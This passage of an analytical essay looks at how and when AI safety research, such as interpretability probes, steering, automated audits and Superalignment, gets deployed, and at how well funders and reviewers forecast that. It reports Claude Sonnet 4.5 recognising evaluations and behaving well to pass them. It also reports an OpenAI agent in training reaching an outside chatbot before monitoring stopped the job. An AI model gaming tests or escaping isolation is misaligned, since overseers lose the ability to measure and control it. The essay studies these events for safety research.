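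According to Nanda, SAEs are good at suggesting what might be going on inside a model when researchers have no idea, but simpler tools work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. A company that wants to catch cyberattacks already knows what it is looking for, so misuse detection was a poor first use for SAEs, though this was harder to see in 2023.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

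One commenter on the December announcement called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the field's reverence for a few leading figures. The commenter had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in AI safety because they had doubts about it.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. Because a model takes up terabytes, they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind without leaving out the rare cases where accidents happen.

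They also list earlier disappointments. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drive a model's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the model with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern did not hold in another dataset. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one skill in a large model, but the explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

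The critics' argument is an outside view with a pessimistic base rate, and anyone using it would have been right about SAE probes. But the critics chose disappointing cases. A list of "methods that use a model's activations" would also include linear probes, which have succeeded. Hendrycks and Hiscott already knew about DeepMind's negative result when they published in May 2025, two months after it came out, and they used it as evidence. The 2021 omission came early enough to count as foresight, but leaving a topic off a list doesn't provide a probability that can be scored.

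Their general verdict, that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent", looked too harsh within months. But the method that made it look too harsh was close to the one they recommended, representation engineering, which finds patterns across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. Hendrycks had worked on representation engineering, so he had an interest in its success.

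### Those who still want full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, written by an OpenAI researcher in a personal capacity, appeared a few days after DeepMind's announcement and defends the original goal. It argues that when two explanations of a model's behaviour predict the same outputs, researchers can only tell which is right by examining the model's internals. It also argues that people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working on a later, very different model.

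The essay cites measurable progress. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour of a small model took more than 1,500 channels, spread across over two dozen components of 64 channels each. A newer method, announced in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it involves training new models that are easier to read, and nobody has yet extended it to the models companies sell. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls the method "a very ambitious bet" that has so far been less immediately useful than other approaches.

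A sceptic replied that fully understanding a model is probably impossible. To answer even one question about it with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that could make the answer wrong. The sceptic still wanted some researchers to pursue the goal.

Much of this disagreement is about how long to wait. A supporter of the ambitious work suggested calling a research direction promising if it could produce something useful given ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years and particularly values results within two to five, in case very powerful AI arrives soon. Both sides could agree that useful results are eight years away, and one would call the work promising while the other would look for a different project. So it is too early to say that the forecast for the ambitious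 agenda was wrong.

### Steering in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The December announcement opens with the usual tests for misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail, that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. According to Google DeepMind, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. However, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them.

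Anthropic's interpretability researchers responded with steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. They gave the model a pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real situation, and took the difference between the activations. They then subtracted some multiple of that difference while the model went through the misalignment tests:

$$v = x_{\text{test}} - x_{\text{real}}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x - \alpha v$$

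Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When the model was less likely to treat its situation as a test, its measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

The lower figure was clearly misleading, but 8% is not a reliable estimate of how Sonnet 4.5 behaves with customers. DeepMind's team describes such tests as highly contrived. The subtracted difference might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case the subtraction would have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doubts this happened but considers it important to check. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* adds that the steered model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not rule out that the model's low deception rates in Apollo's own tests were partly due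 to its awareness of being tested.

Researchers had published steering methods by 2023, and little engineering remained before they could be applied, but no company needed them yet. People had speculated for years that models would behave differently when tested, but had seen only minor signs of it before 2025. Once the problem appeared, Anthropic could use steering on it immediately. A forecaster in 2023 who considered only the remaining engineering would have expected steering to be used sooner than it was.

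The DeepMind team also admits that a year earlier, it would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract idea such as "this is a test". In practice, a single pair of prompts worked best.

Still, SAEs had a part in the audit. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes Anthropic's researchers using SAE latents both to track the model's growing awareness of tests during training and to steer against it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* devotes several pages to the steering experiments. SAEs were therefore helping to test a commercial model by September, although the agenda's best-known supporters had turned away from it in March. They were useful for this narrower job even though they had not become the general solution people hoped for.

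### From publication to product

Other safety methods reached use after anything from a few months to more than five years.

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a computer program could learn from human preferences. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, and the program learned to do more of what they liked. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. Four and a half years later, in January 2022, OpenAI made language models tuned on human feedback the default for its business customers. That November, nearly five and a half years after the original work, it launched ChatGPT, which it had trained with a later version of the 2017 method. Strauss and colleagues credit this line of work with helping to make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent.

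The 2017 paper gave no date for commercial use, so there is no forecast to check. A forecast would have been very hard to make. The experiments involved simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI had not yet released its first GPT model, so a careful inside view in 2017 would have been about robots.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, proposed automating audits in August 2021. One person or model would plant a flaw in an AI system and another would try to find it, with the aim of eventually handing the search to AI. About four years later, in September 2025, the Sonnet 4.5 system card included results from an automated auditor. By then Hubinger had joined Anthropic and helped write a study in which teams searched a model for a goal that colleagues had planted in it. His proposal and Anthropic's automated audits are clearly related, though Anthropic might have automated them anyway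 as models became able to do the work.

Classifiers that screen conversations went from publication to use much faster. Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers paper at the end of January 2025 and used such classifiers to protect Claude Opus 4 in May, less than four months later. Anthropic both did the research and owned the product, and it had promised to have stronger protections ready. That interval also starts at publication, so it leaves out the time Anthropic spent on the method beforehand.

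### Goals with a date attached

Two well-known goals do have dates, and neither date has passed.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, which aimed to solve within four years the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would give the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to do the rest of the research. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said that the team had struggled to get computing power.

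The deadline is July 2027, so it is too early to know whether the goal will be met. The disbanding makes success less likely but is weak evidence about whether the plan was technically sound. Automating research, which may have sounded like the most far-fetched part, has advanced a lot since then, as Jaffe and Sherburn's tests show.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also gave a slower forecast in the same essay. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that he expected something like an MRI scan for AI in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

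Interpretability has become part of Anthropic's routine. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, describes researchers examining the model's internals as part of its assessment. But regular use does not show that the tools catch most problems, because nobody has a full list of the problems to catch. If researchers planted problems on purpose, as Hubinger suggested, they would know how many there were to find. Even then, a planted goal might be easier to find than one that arose by accident. In the study with the hidden goal, some teams could find it by searching the training data for suspicious documents, a method Google DeepMind doubts would work on a real case.

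The cases look like this when set against what people had actually said in advance:

| Work | Expectation | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE probes | Better than linear probes on new attacks | Worse | Too optimistic |
| Linear probes | Usable for monitoring in March 2025 | Google had misuse probes in use by January 2026 | Small, if any |
| Steering away from "this is a test" | SAEs would make it easier | One pair of prompts worked best | Too pessimistic about the simple method |
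| Learning from preferences, 2017 | No date | ChatGPT in November 2022 | No forecast to score |
| Automated auditing, 2021 | No date | In use by September 2025 | No forecast to score |
| Superalignment, 2023 | Main problems solved by July 2027 | Team disbanded in May 2024 | Not yet known |
| Reliable detection by interpretability, 2025 | By 2027 | In use, but reliability unknown | Not yet known |

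The three expectations that can be scored are about how well a method would work, not when a company would adopt it. DeepMind's researchers described two of them only after the results were in. The table is therefore not direct evidence that safety researchers' predicted dates are usually too early or too late.

### Why these cases give no base rate

The share of rows where a company used the method is not a success rate, because how an agenda turned out has a lot to do with whether people remember it. Learning from preferences is famous because hundreds of millions of people use products built on it. A 2017 paper whose method was never taken up would not be on the list. Some failures are famous too, especially those that involve a well-known company and a public resignation.

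Suppose someone can recall eight agendas, and four of them reached use. Let $m$ be how many times likelier people are to remember an agenda that reached use than one that did not. Then

$$\text{true odds of use} = \frac{\text{odds among remembered cases}}{m}$$

The remembered odds of success are 4 to 4. If people are eight times as likely to remember successes as failures, the true odds are 1 to 8, a success rate of 11%. If they are twice as likely to remember failures, the true odds are 2 to 1, a success rate of 67%. Nobody knows the size of this memory bias, $m$, for alignment research, so the eight cases are consistent with both rates. Adding more remembered cases would not help, because they would have the same unknown bias.

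Deciding what counts as one agenda is another problem. SAEs could count as one failure, as a general method for reading activations, or as one failure and one success, if the latents used in the Sonnet 4.5 audit are counted separately. With so few cases, a single choice like this changes the rate a good deal.

### Two counts of the research itself

Two larger datasets avoid relying on memory, since each starts from a list of publications. Neither counts how many results reached use.

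Strauss and colleagues looked for papers on risks that arise once people use AI products, including medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasion and false statements by models. After dividing credit for shared papers, they found 217 from the six universities and 67 from the five companies. That is 6% of the universities' papers on generative AI and 4% of the companies', and these totals include papers that are not about safety. Only four papers in the whole database addressed the practice of moderating and filtering what models do.

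This is good evidence that researchers publish little about how deployed systems behave, but poor evidence about how much research gets applied, because a paper's topic doesn't show whether anyone uses its results. A paper on a probe for harmful prompts could lead to a product within a year and contain none of the keywords used in the search, while a paper about misinformation could match the search and have no practical effect. Companies also keep some findings to themselves, and may be least willing to publish about the safeguards they rely on. With so little published about what happens after release, forecasters have few past cases to compare a new method with.

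The other dataset comes from a September 2026 analysis of 521 papers and posts taken from annual reviews of AI safety research. An AI model scored 477 of them on how much they depended on the most capable models of their day. The other 44 contained too little information to score.

| Dependence on the most capable models | Contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, or weaker models were enough | 307 | 64.4% |
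| Stronger models helped but were not essential | 157 | 32.9% |
| The main result needed them | 13 | 2.7% |

Among the most cited quarter of papers, 7.3% needed the most capable models. The analyst checked ten scores by hand, agreed with five, and differed by one level on the other five. None of the ten was in the top category, so the check can't show how accurate the 2.7% is. In a sample of 100, telling the AI model to be more generous or more strict moved that share only between 0% and 5%, which suggests the true figure is small. The dataset leaves out unpublished work inside the companies, where dependence on the newest models is probably greatest.

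The 2.7% measures what researchers needed to get a result, not the share of safety research that is close to application. The other 97.3% is not necessarily far from application. Learning from preferences needed no language model in 2017, and it became one of the most widely used methods in the field. The misuse probes also began as tests on small open models.

The score could still be related to application, but partly because some research that needs a frontier model is already part of building one. Deliberative alignment, a way of training models to reason about safety rules before answering, is in the top category. OpenAI developed it on o1, a model it was about to sell, and used it to train that model, which is why the research needed a frontier model. Moving a different project onto a frontier model would not give it the same chance of use.

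The dataset is a reminder that a new method tested only on a small model has usually not yet taken the first step toward use, which is working on a current frontier model. It doesn't show how often methods pass that step. The list itself could help answer that, because the annual reviews recorded the work before anyone knew how it would turn out. Someone could check whether a company had used each entry from the 2023 review by the end of 2026, which would give a base rate that doesn't depend on memory.

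### What a missed date can tell us

If OpenAI has not met its Superalignment goal by July 2027, the planning fallacy will be only one possible explanation. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and said that success was not guaranteed. If its leaders privately gave it a 20% chance, they expected to fail, and their judgment may have been fine. They may also have chosen a bold date to attract staff or attention. And a team that loses its leaders and its computing power in the first year will probably miss even a realistic target.

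The SAE case fits the psychological explanations even less neatly. Psychological distance should have been a small problem for DeepMind's team, which worked at a company that builds frontier models, handled activations every day and knew the technical details better than almost anyone. The planning fallacy doesn't apply, because the failed prediction was about an experiment's result rather than its finishing time. By its own account, the team spent too long improving a measure whose connection to usefulness it had not established. Neglect of the outside view fits better, given the earlier disappointments in interpretability, but that explanation is easy to supply in hindsight.

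If researchers name the date by which they think an agenda is as likely as not to be in use, they should miss half of those dates even if they are perfectly calibrated. Showing that psychology was responsible for missed dates would require forecasts recorded in advance, with probabilities and reasons, and evidence that the errors were larger where the supposed cause was stronger. For example, psychological distance would be a plausible cause if the same researchers made worse forecasts about other companies' models than about their own, after allowing for how much they knew about each.

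## How well funders foresee use, and what incentives explain

At least two large charitable funders record forecasts with probabilities. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the forecasts of Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), whose causes include risks from AI. The form its staff use to recommend a grant has an optional section for predictions, each with a probability and a date. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of the 1,345 that had come due, they had scored 743 as true or false.

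Open Philanthropy published the counts for each level of confidence, grouped here into wider bands:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 17% |
| 20% to 40% | 133 | 33% |
| 40% to 60% | 251 | 53% |
| 60% to 80% | 224 | 67% |
| Over 80% | 49 | 80% |

The staff were fairly well calibrated. They did worst when they were more than 90% sure, where only five of eight predictions came true, but eight is very few. Their average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% every time. The score splits into three parts:

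$$0.217 \approx 0.004 - 0.037 + 0.250$$

The 0.004 is the penalty for poor calibration, the 0.037 is the credit for discrimination, and the 0.250 is the score of someone who knows only that about half of the predictions come true. A perfect forecaster would get a discrimination credit of 0.25. These forecasters' confidence usually matched how often they were right, but they were not much good at telling which predictions would come true, possibly because they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

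Forecasts over longer periods were about as accurate as those over shorter ones. This seems to be only weak evidence against distance in time as a source of error, because the staff chose their own questions. Prieto suggests they may have avoided distant events that looked too hard to predict.

### Few forecasts about use

None of the seven sample predictions in the analysis is about whether anyone would use a piece of research. The closest is a 20% chance that somebody would run a trial that deliberately exposed vaccinated volunteers to COVID-19. Others are about hiring, opening offices in new countries, or whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. The example for a research institute in Prieto's slides, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), is an 80% chance that it would hire at least two postdocs by July 2022.

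Nobody has published a count of the predictions by type. In the forum discussion of Open Philanthropy's analysis, a reader proposed sorting them, and Prieto replied that doing this for the whole database was probably impossible. The good calibration was measured on forecasts that seem to be mostly about what grantees would do. A grantmaker who is good at predicting whether an institute will hire two people may be unable to predict whether a company will install the probe those people build.

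The people who made the predictions usually also scored them. 487 predictions were overdue for scoring. No later analysis of this kind seems to be public. In 2024 Open Philanthropy said its work on internal forecasting would be "less public". Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026, though its grantmakers still make predictions about their own grants.

The other funder is GiveWell, which mainly supports health programmes in poor countries. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had been resolved. Events happened slightly less often than GiveWell's researchers expected when they had thought them likely, and slightly more often when they had thought them unlikely.

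GiveWell also found that its own staff and the organisations it funds were often too optimistic about timelines. In January 2022, for example, it gave a 60% chance that its estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. By then there wasn't enough new data to update the estimate, so GiveWell plans to check the prediction when it does the update. That is sensible for judging whether the programme works, but the delay never counts against the forecast, so a funder could have excellent calibration on paper and still be wrong about nearly every date.

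### Review scores and later output

Science agencies have much longer records than charities, although their reviewers score proposals rather than give probabilities. The largest set of these records comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Its panels rank each application against others on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

Two teams analysed these scores and came to apparently opposite conclusions. The first studied 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008, comparing those from the same field and year whose applicants had similar records. Grants with scores about ten points worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. The reviewers had apparently noticed something about the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' CVs.

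Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. They found that a random grant from the more-cited half had a better score than a random grant from the less-cited half only 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

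Both results can be true. In the narrower range, a score ten points better was still associated with about 96 more citations on average. But the standard deviation across individual grants was around 600 citations, so the score accounted for only about 1% of the variation. An agency that funds thousands of grants gains something from an average difference of 96 citations, but a funder choosing between two strong proposals learns almost nothing from knowing that one scored 8 and the other 14.

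Part of the 96 may also be an artefact. Fang and colleagues point out that, over the years, papers collected more citations while competition for grants pushed the scores of funded applications down (lower is better). These two trends would link good scores to citations even if reviewers had no foresight. The first team avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year.

Citations and patents are different from application. A company can patent a drug and never sell it, and an AI company can use a probe without citing or patenting anything. The 101 promising medical papers described earlier all appeared in leading journals, but only five led to a licensed treatment. Reviewers who could predict citations perfectly might still predict use poorly.

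Both analyses also leave out the rejected applications, so they can't show how many good projects the panels turned away.

### Reviewers who know the field too well

Scores also depend on who is reviewing. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers, some expert in the disease area (hormone disorders) and some from other fields, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. The reviewers, who did not know whose proposals they were reading, gave 2,130 scores, from 1 to 10, for likely impact on patients, care or research.

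The team measured "intellectual distance" by comparing the subject keywords of a proposal with those of the reviewer's own papers. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The most distant proposals scored about 1.1 points higher than the closest, or 0.86 points higher after adjusting for differences in reviewers' generosity. Proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, so the difference can't be due to experts having received worse ones.

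Boudreau and colleagues favour the explanation that experts notice more problems. Anyone can see a proposal's promise, but it takes an expert to spot that an assay won't work. Distant reviewers may therefore have been more generous because they didn't know about the obstacles, and not because of psychological distance, which is supposed to produce the same pattern. Mount and colleagues also found, in a study of managers and self-driving taxis, that distance does not always make people generous.

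Nobody knows which reviewers were right, because the experiment did not track what happened to the proposals. The experts may have seen real flaws, or given too much weight to difficulties that a good team would have solved. The choice of reviewer still matters for a safety funder, because ranking the proposals by their closest reviewers alone moved each one by an average of 32 places out of 150.

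Novel proposals also scored lower. The team counted a proposal as novel if its pairs of keywords had rarely or never appeared together in earlier papers. In their main model, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points below the least novel, and most of the drop came from the most novel fifth. This result is less certain than the one on distance. The team could not randomly assign novelty, so they adjusted for factors such as each proposal's topic, length and author, using only 689 of the scores. Without those adjustments the difference was 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. The team also could not rule out that novel ideas really are less promising on average.

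Reviewers might have marked down proposals close to their own work to protect it from rivals. The team looked for signs of this, such as extra harshness toward proposals that were both close and novel, and found none. But the estimate of that extra effect was −0.38 with a standard error of 1.06, so the team could have missed a fair amount of self-interest.

### Promises that help to win a grant

Applicants have a more obvious interest in the forecasts than reviewers do. A researcher who writes that a company could be using a probe within a year has a better chance of a grant than one who writes that this might take five years and will probably never happen. If the probe is then late, the incentive alone, rather than psychology, may explain the error.

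Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, distinguishes two sources of overly optimistic forecasts. Optimism bias is an honest mistake, while strategic misrepresentation is deliberately distorting information to get something, such as approval for a project. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) marks the difference by calling optimism bias "self-deception". Flyvbjerg's examples come mostly from railways, roads and buildings. One consultant recalled asking an engineer why cost estimates were always too low and being told that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

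In 2003 Flyvbjerg argued this point with Kahneman and Lovallo in *Harvard Business Review*. He wrote that their account of the planning fallacy seemed valid mainly where political pressure was insignificant. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013) argues that honest optimism is a credible explanation for beginners' underestimates, but that experienced forecasters should have learned from so many overruns. Kahneman and Lovallo doubted that experts learn so reliably from mistakes. The thesis students who remembered missing their own predictions, and explained each miss away, give some support to that doubt.

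Kahneman later asked to meet people who worked under this kind of pressure, and Flyvbjerg arranged an interview with planners in New York. The two agreed that honest bias and misrepresentation both play a part, and that misrepresentation matters more when the stakes and the pressure are high. For small projects that senior managers ignore, Flyvbjerg expects most of the bias to be honest.

By that rule, Apart Research's request for $820,000 looks like a case of honest optimism, because the sum is small compared with the cost of a subway line. But pressure depends on how much the applicant needs the money. A small research group that loses its only grant may have to close, while an official whose tram project falls through still has a job.

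Incentives can also make research look further from use than it is. Some funders want to pay only for work that companies would not do themselves. Applicants to these funders have a reason to play down any interest companies already have.

Direct evidence of misrepresentation is hard to get because people have to admit to it. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes two studies that got forecasters to talk about it. In one, officials, planners and consultants on large British transport projects described strong incentives to stress benefits and play down costs and risks when seeking approval. Such interviews show that the practice exists, but not what share of forecasting errors it causes.

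Grantmakers also have an incentive to be optimistic, because they have to persuade their own organisation to approve a grant. One reader of Prieto's analysis suggested this as a reason for Open Philanthropy's poor results on forecasts above 90%. If so, the effect on the whole record was small. Only 2% of the predictions were about bad outcomes, so widespread optimism should have raised the average forecast well above the 51% of predictions that came true. The average was only about 55% even if every forecast was at the top of its ten-point band.

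### Disappointment without bias

Funded projects can do worse on average than forecast even if the forecasters are honest and have no bias toward optimism. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals. Half have a 20% chance of being used and half have a 40% chance, but the funder can't see these figures. An assessor's estimates are ten percentage points too high half the time and ten points too low the other half. The weaker proposals therefore get estimates of 10% or 30%, and the stronger ones 30% or 50%.

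| Proposals funded | Average estimate | Average true chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| The 75 with estimates of 30% or more | 36.7% | 33.3% | 3.3 points |
| The 25 with estimates of 50% | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

A funder with money for 25 grants will pick the last group and expect 12 or 13 to be used, but only about ten will be. Some of the top proposals are good, and others were rated too highly by chance. Proposals that were rated too low are rejected, so nobody discovers the error.

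Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove that under very general conditions, honest but noisy estimates will be too optimistic on average for the projects that go ahead, as long as the estimates influence which ones do. They were replying to Flyvbjerg, who had argued that honest errors would be spread more evenly around zero. That is true of all the projects considered, but not of those chosen. They simulated planners picking the 100 best-looking projects from 461 proposed Swedish road and rail investments, and found that plausible amounts of noise could produce large shortfalls. They also say there is substantial evidence that deception occurs.

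The table also illustrates two of their other results. Stricter selection makes the disappointment worse, because only the most optimistic estimates pass. But choosing by the estimates is still worthwhile, because the 25 chosen proposals have a 40% chance of use, compared with 30% for 25 picked at random. A funder who gives up on forecasts after a run of disappointments would therefore do worse.

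These estimates are unbiased but not calibrated, since only 40% of the proposals rated 50% get used. The remedy is to move every estimate halfway toward the average of 30%, much as Kahneman and Tversky recommend. The 50% becomes 40% and the 10% becomes 20%, which matches how often the proposals get used. The ranking stays the same, so the funder would choose the same 25 proposals but expect 10 successes instead of 12 or 13.

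Applying such a correction without asking what caused the gap would also be a mistake. If applicants learn that a funder halves every probability they state, an applicant who honestly estimates 30% has reason to write 60%, because the funder would count 30% as 15%.

Selection begins before the funder sees a proposal, because a researcher with ten ideas will probably propose the one that looks most promising, and that judgment is noisy too. But selection can't explain everything. Buehler's 37 thesis students weren't chosen for the dates they predicted, and they still finished about three weeks later than they predicted.

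### Telling the explanations apart

All three explanations predict that funded research will fall short of its forecasts, but they make different predictions about forecasts that funders do not normally collect.

| Forecasts to compare | Honest optimism | Misrepresentation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's private forecast and the one in the proposal | Equally hopeful | Private one less hopeful | Equally hopeful |
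| Outcomes and forecasts for all proposals, including rejected ones | Forecasts too hopeful | Forecasts too hopeful | Forecasts right on average |
| Forecasts by an informed outsider with nothing to gain and by the applicant | Outsider often less hopeful | Outsider less hopeful | No consistent difference |

A private forecast is the best test for misrepresentation. A funder could ask applicants for a second forecast, keep it sealed until after the decision, and pay a small prize for accuracy. Applicants would have to trust that nobody would open it early. Some may also have come to believe their own pitch. Their sealed forecasts would then be just as optimistic, and the test would miss an effect that incentives had caused.

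Outsiders' forecasts are easier to get, and FutureSearch already sells them, but they are less informative. Honest optimism, like the incentive to win a grant, would produce a gap between applicants' forecasts and outsiders'. It produced one between the students and the observers in Buehler's tutorial experiment, where no grant was at stake. The gap also doesn't show who is right, since those observers were too pessimistic.

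Following up rejected proposals would show whether selection makes forecasts for funded projects look too optimistic, but rejection itself makes use less likely. FutureSearch avoids this problem by giving one probability with the donor's money and another without it. The funder can score the first for funded projects and the second for rejected ones. Some excess optimism would remain even across all proposals if researchers had already picked their most promising ideas before applying.

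Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest a test that needs data only on funded projects. If selection explains the overestimates and the noise adds to the true value, the overestimates should be largest for the projects that turned out worst. The test would work for an outcome like the number of companies that adopt a method, but not for a yes-or-no outcome, because a 50% forecast is always too high for a project that fails and too low for one that succeeds. Weak applicants may also exaggerate more than strong ones, which would produce the same pattern.

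A funder could also change the incentives and see whether the forecasts change. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends rewarding planners for realistic estimates and making the institution that proposes a project share its financial risk. If a safety funder announced that it would consider applicants' past accuracy in future decisions, and applicants then moved their promised dates back by a year, incentives would probably explain the earlier optimism. Buehler's students were just as optimistic when they knew the researchers would check their accuracy, but they had nothing to lose by being wrong.

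## Stories of how a result would be deployed: the case for and against

Rewarding accuracy might reduce deliberate exaggeration, but honest errors would remain. A deployment story might help correct those errors. It is a written account of who would use a research result, on which system, to make which decision, and what must happen first.

Researchers already write several things similar to these stories. A theory of change explains how a line of work would lead to some wider benefit. A proxy task is an objective test that researchers can run now as a stand-in for the real goal. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for some purpose, such as release. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has long asked people who propose projects a set of questions named after George Heilmeier, its director in the 1970s. They cover what the project is trying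 to do, how people do it today, what is new, who cares, what it will cost, how long it will take, and how to check progress.

For the misuse probe, they might look like this:

| Document | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Theory of change | Cheap monitoring lets companies screen every conversation, so fewer attackers get help |
| Proxy task | Separating harmful prompts from harmless ones in a test set with long prompts and new jailbreaks |
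| Safety case | Evidence that the model is safe enough to release because the probe and other safeguards stop nearly all attacks |
| Heilmeier answers | What companies use now, what the probe adds, its cost and schedule, and tests along the way |
| Deployment story | From June, a company's misuse team uses the probe to decide which conversations to check |

The Heilmeier questions come closest to a deployment story. But a researcher could answer "who cares?" with "anyone worried about cyberattacks" without identifying who would install a probe.

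### A story for the misuse probe

Suppose a company handles ten million harmless conversations a day. A deployment story for the probe might contain the following, with invented numbers:

- User: the company's misuse team, which has 20 analysts.
- System: the model the company plans to release in June, running on its own servers.
- Decision: which conversations to send to a larger language model for a second check, and from there to an analyst.
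- Errors tolerated: the probe may flag 0.2% of harmless conversations and miss 10% of attacks, on long prompts as well as short ones.
- What must be true first: engineers can read the activations without slowing the service by more than 1%, and can retrain the probe within two weeks of getting a new model.
- Result that would end the project: at the same rate of false alarms, the probe catches no more attacks than the cheap text classifier the company already runs.

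The 0.2% comes from the number of analysts. The probe would flag 20,000 harmless conversations a day. If the second check clears 95% of them, 1,000 are left, and 20 analysts can read 50 each. A researcher who had only seen test scores could not work this out.

The acceptable false positive rate depends on what the probe is used for. If the company wanted the probe to cut customers off automatically, a 0.2% rate would end 20,000 innocent conversations a day, which no company would accept. The probe could therefore be years away from this use even if it is ready for the first one.

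### The argument for writing one

The case for deployment stories has three premises:

1. Writing down the details brings out steps that a vague estimate leaves out.
2. The missing steps are usually obstacles.
3. People who see the obstacles correct their estimates.

A story about how a monitor would be deployed can easily leave out how the work gets stopped after an alert. On 20 September 2026, for example, an AI agent in training at OpenAI found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before the company stopped the work. Judging the monitor only by how fast it detected the problem would have missed most of that delay. Writing a story that had to include who stops the job, and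 on what evidence, would probably have revealed the problem. OpenAI's systems now stop a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet.

But people can write a lot of detail without thinking of such steps. Buehler's students, thinking aloud about their assignments, talked mostly about their plans and hardly ever about what might go wrong. Buehler and Griffin found in 2003 that making detailed plans increased people's optimism. A plan mostly consists of things the planner intends to do. A researcher's plan for the probe would include training runs and tests but might leave out the analysts' workload, which is somebody else's concern. The format of a deployment story might help, because a researcher who doesn't know who the user would be or what error rate is tolerable has to leave a visible blank. Nobody seems to have tested whether that improves a forecast.

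### Missing obstacles and missing routes

If a result can't be used until some step succeeds, remembering the step can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged. In that sense the second premise is true by definition. But forecasters also forget ways a result could be used.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to staff, and external deployment to customers. During research, as 日本時事新聞 reports, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. A probe that never reaches a product might still be useful for monitoring models in training, and a story about the misuse team would leave out that use.

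So the probability of one story is a lower limit on the probability of use. Suppose the probe has an 8% chance of use by the misuse team, a 5% chance of use during training, and a 4% chance of use at another company. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.92 \times 0.95 \times 0.96 \approx 0.16$$

or twice the figure for the first story. If all three depend on whether the probe works on a frontier model at all, the total will be lower, but it can't fall below 8%. Someone who carefully multiplies out the steps of a single story and stops there will usually be too pessimistic.

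### Added detail can raise an estimate

The third premise has the most direct evidence against it. *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations that year.

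An invasion together with a suspension can't be more probable than a suspension, because every case of both is also a case of suspension. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% with the invasion and 0.14% without it. A second pair of questions gave a smaller difference. Forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%.

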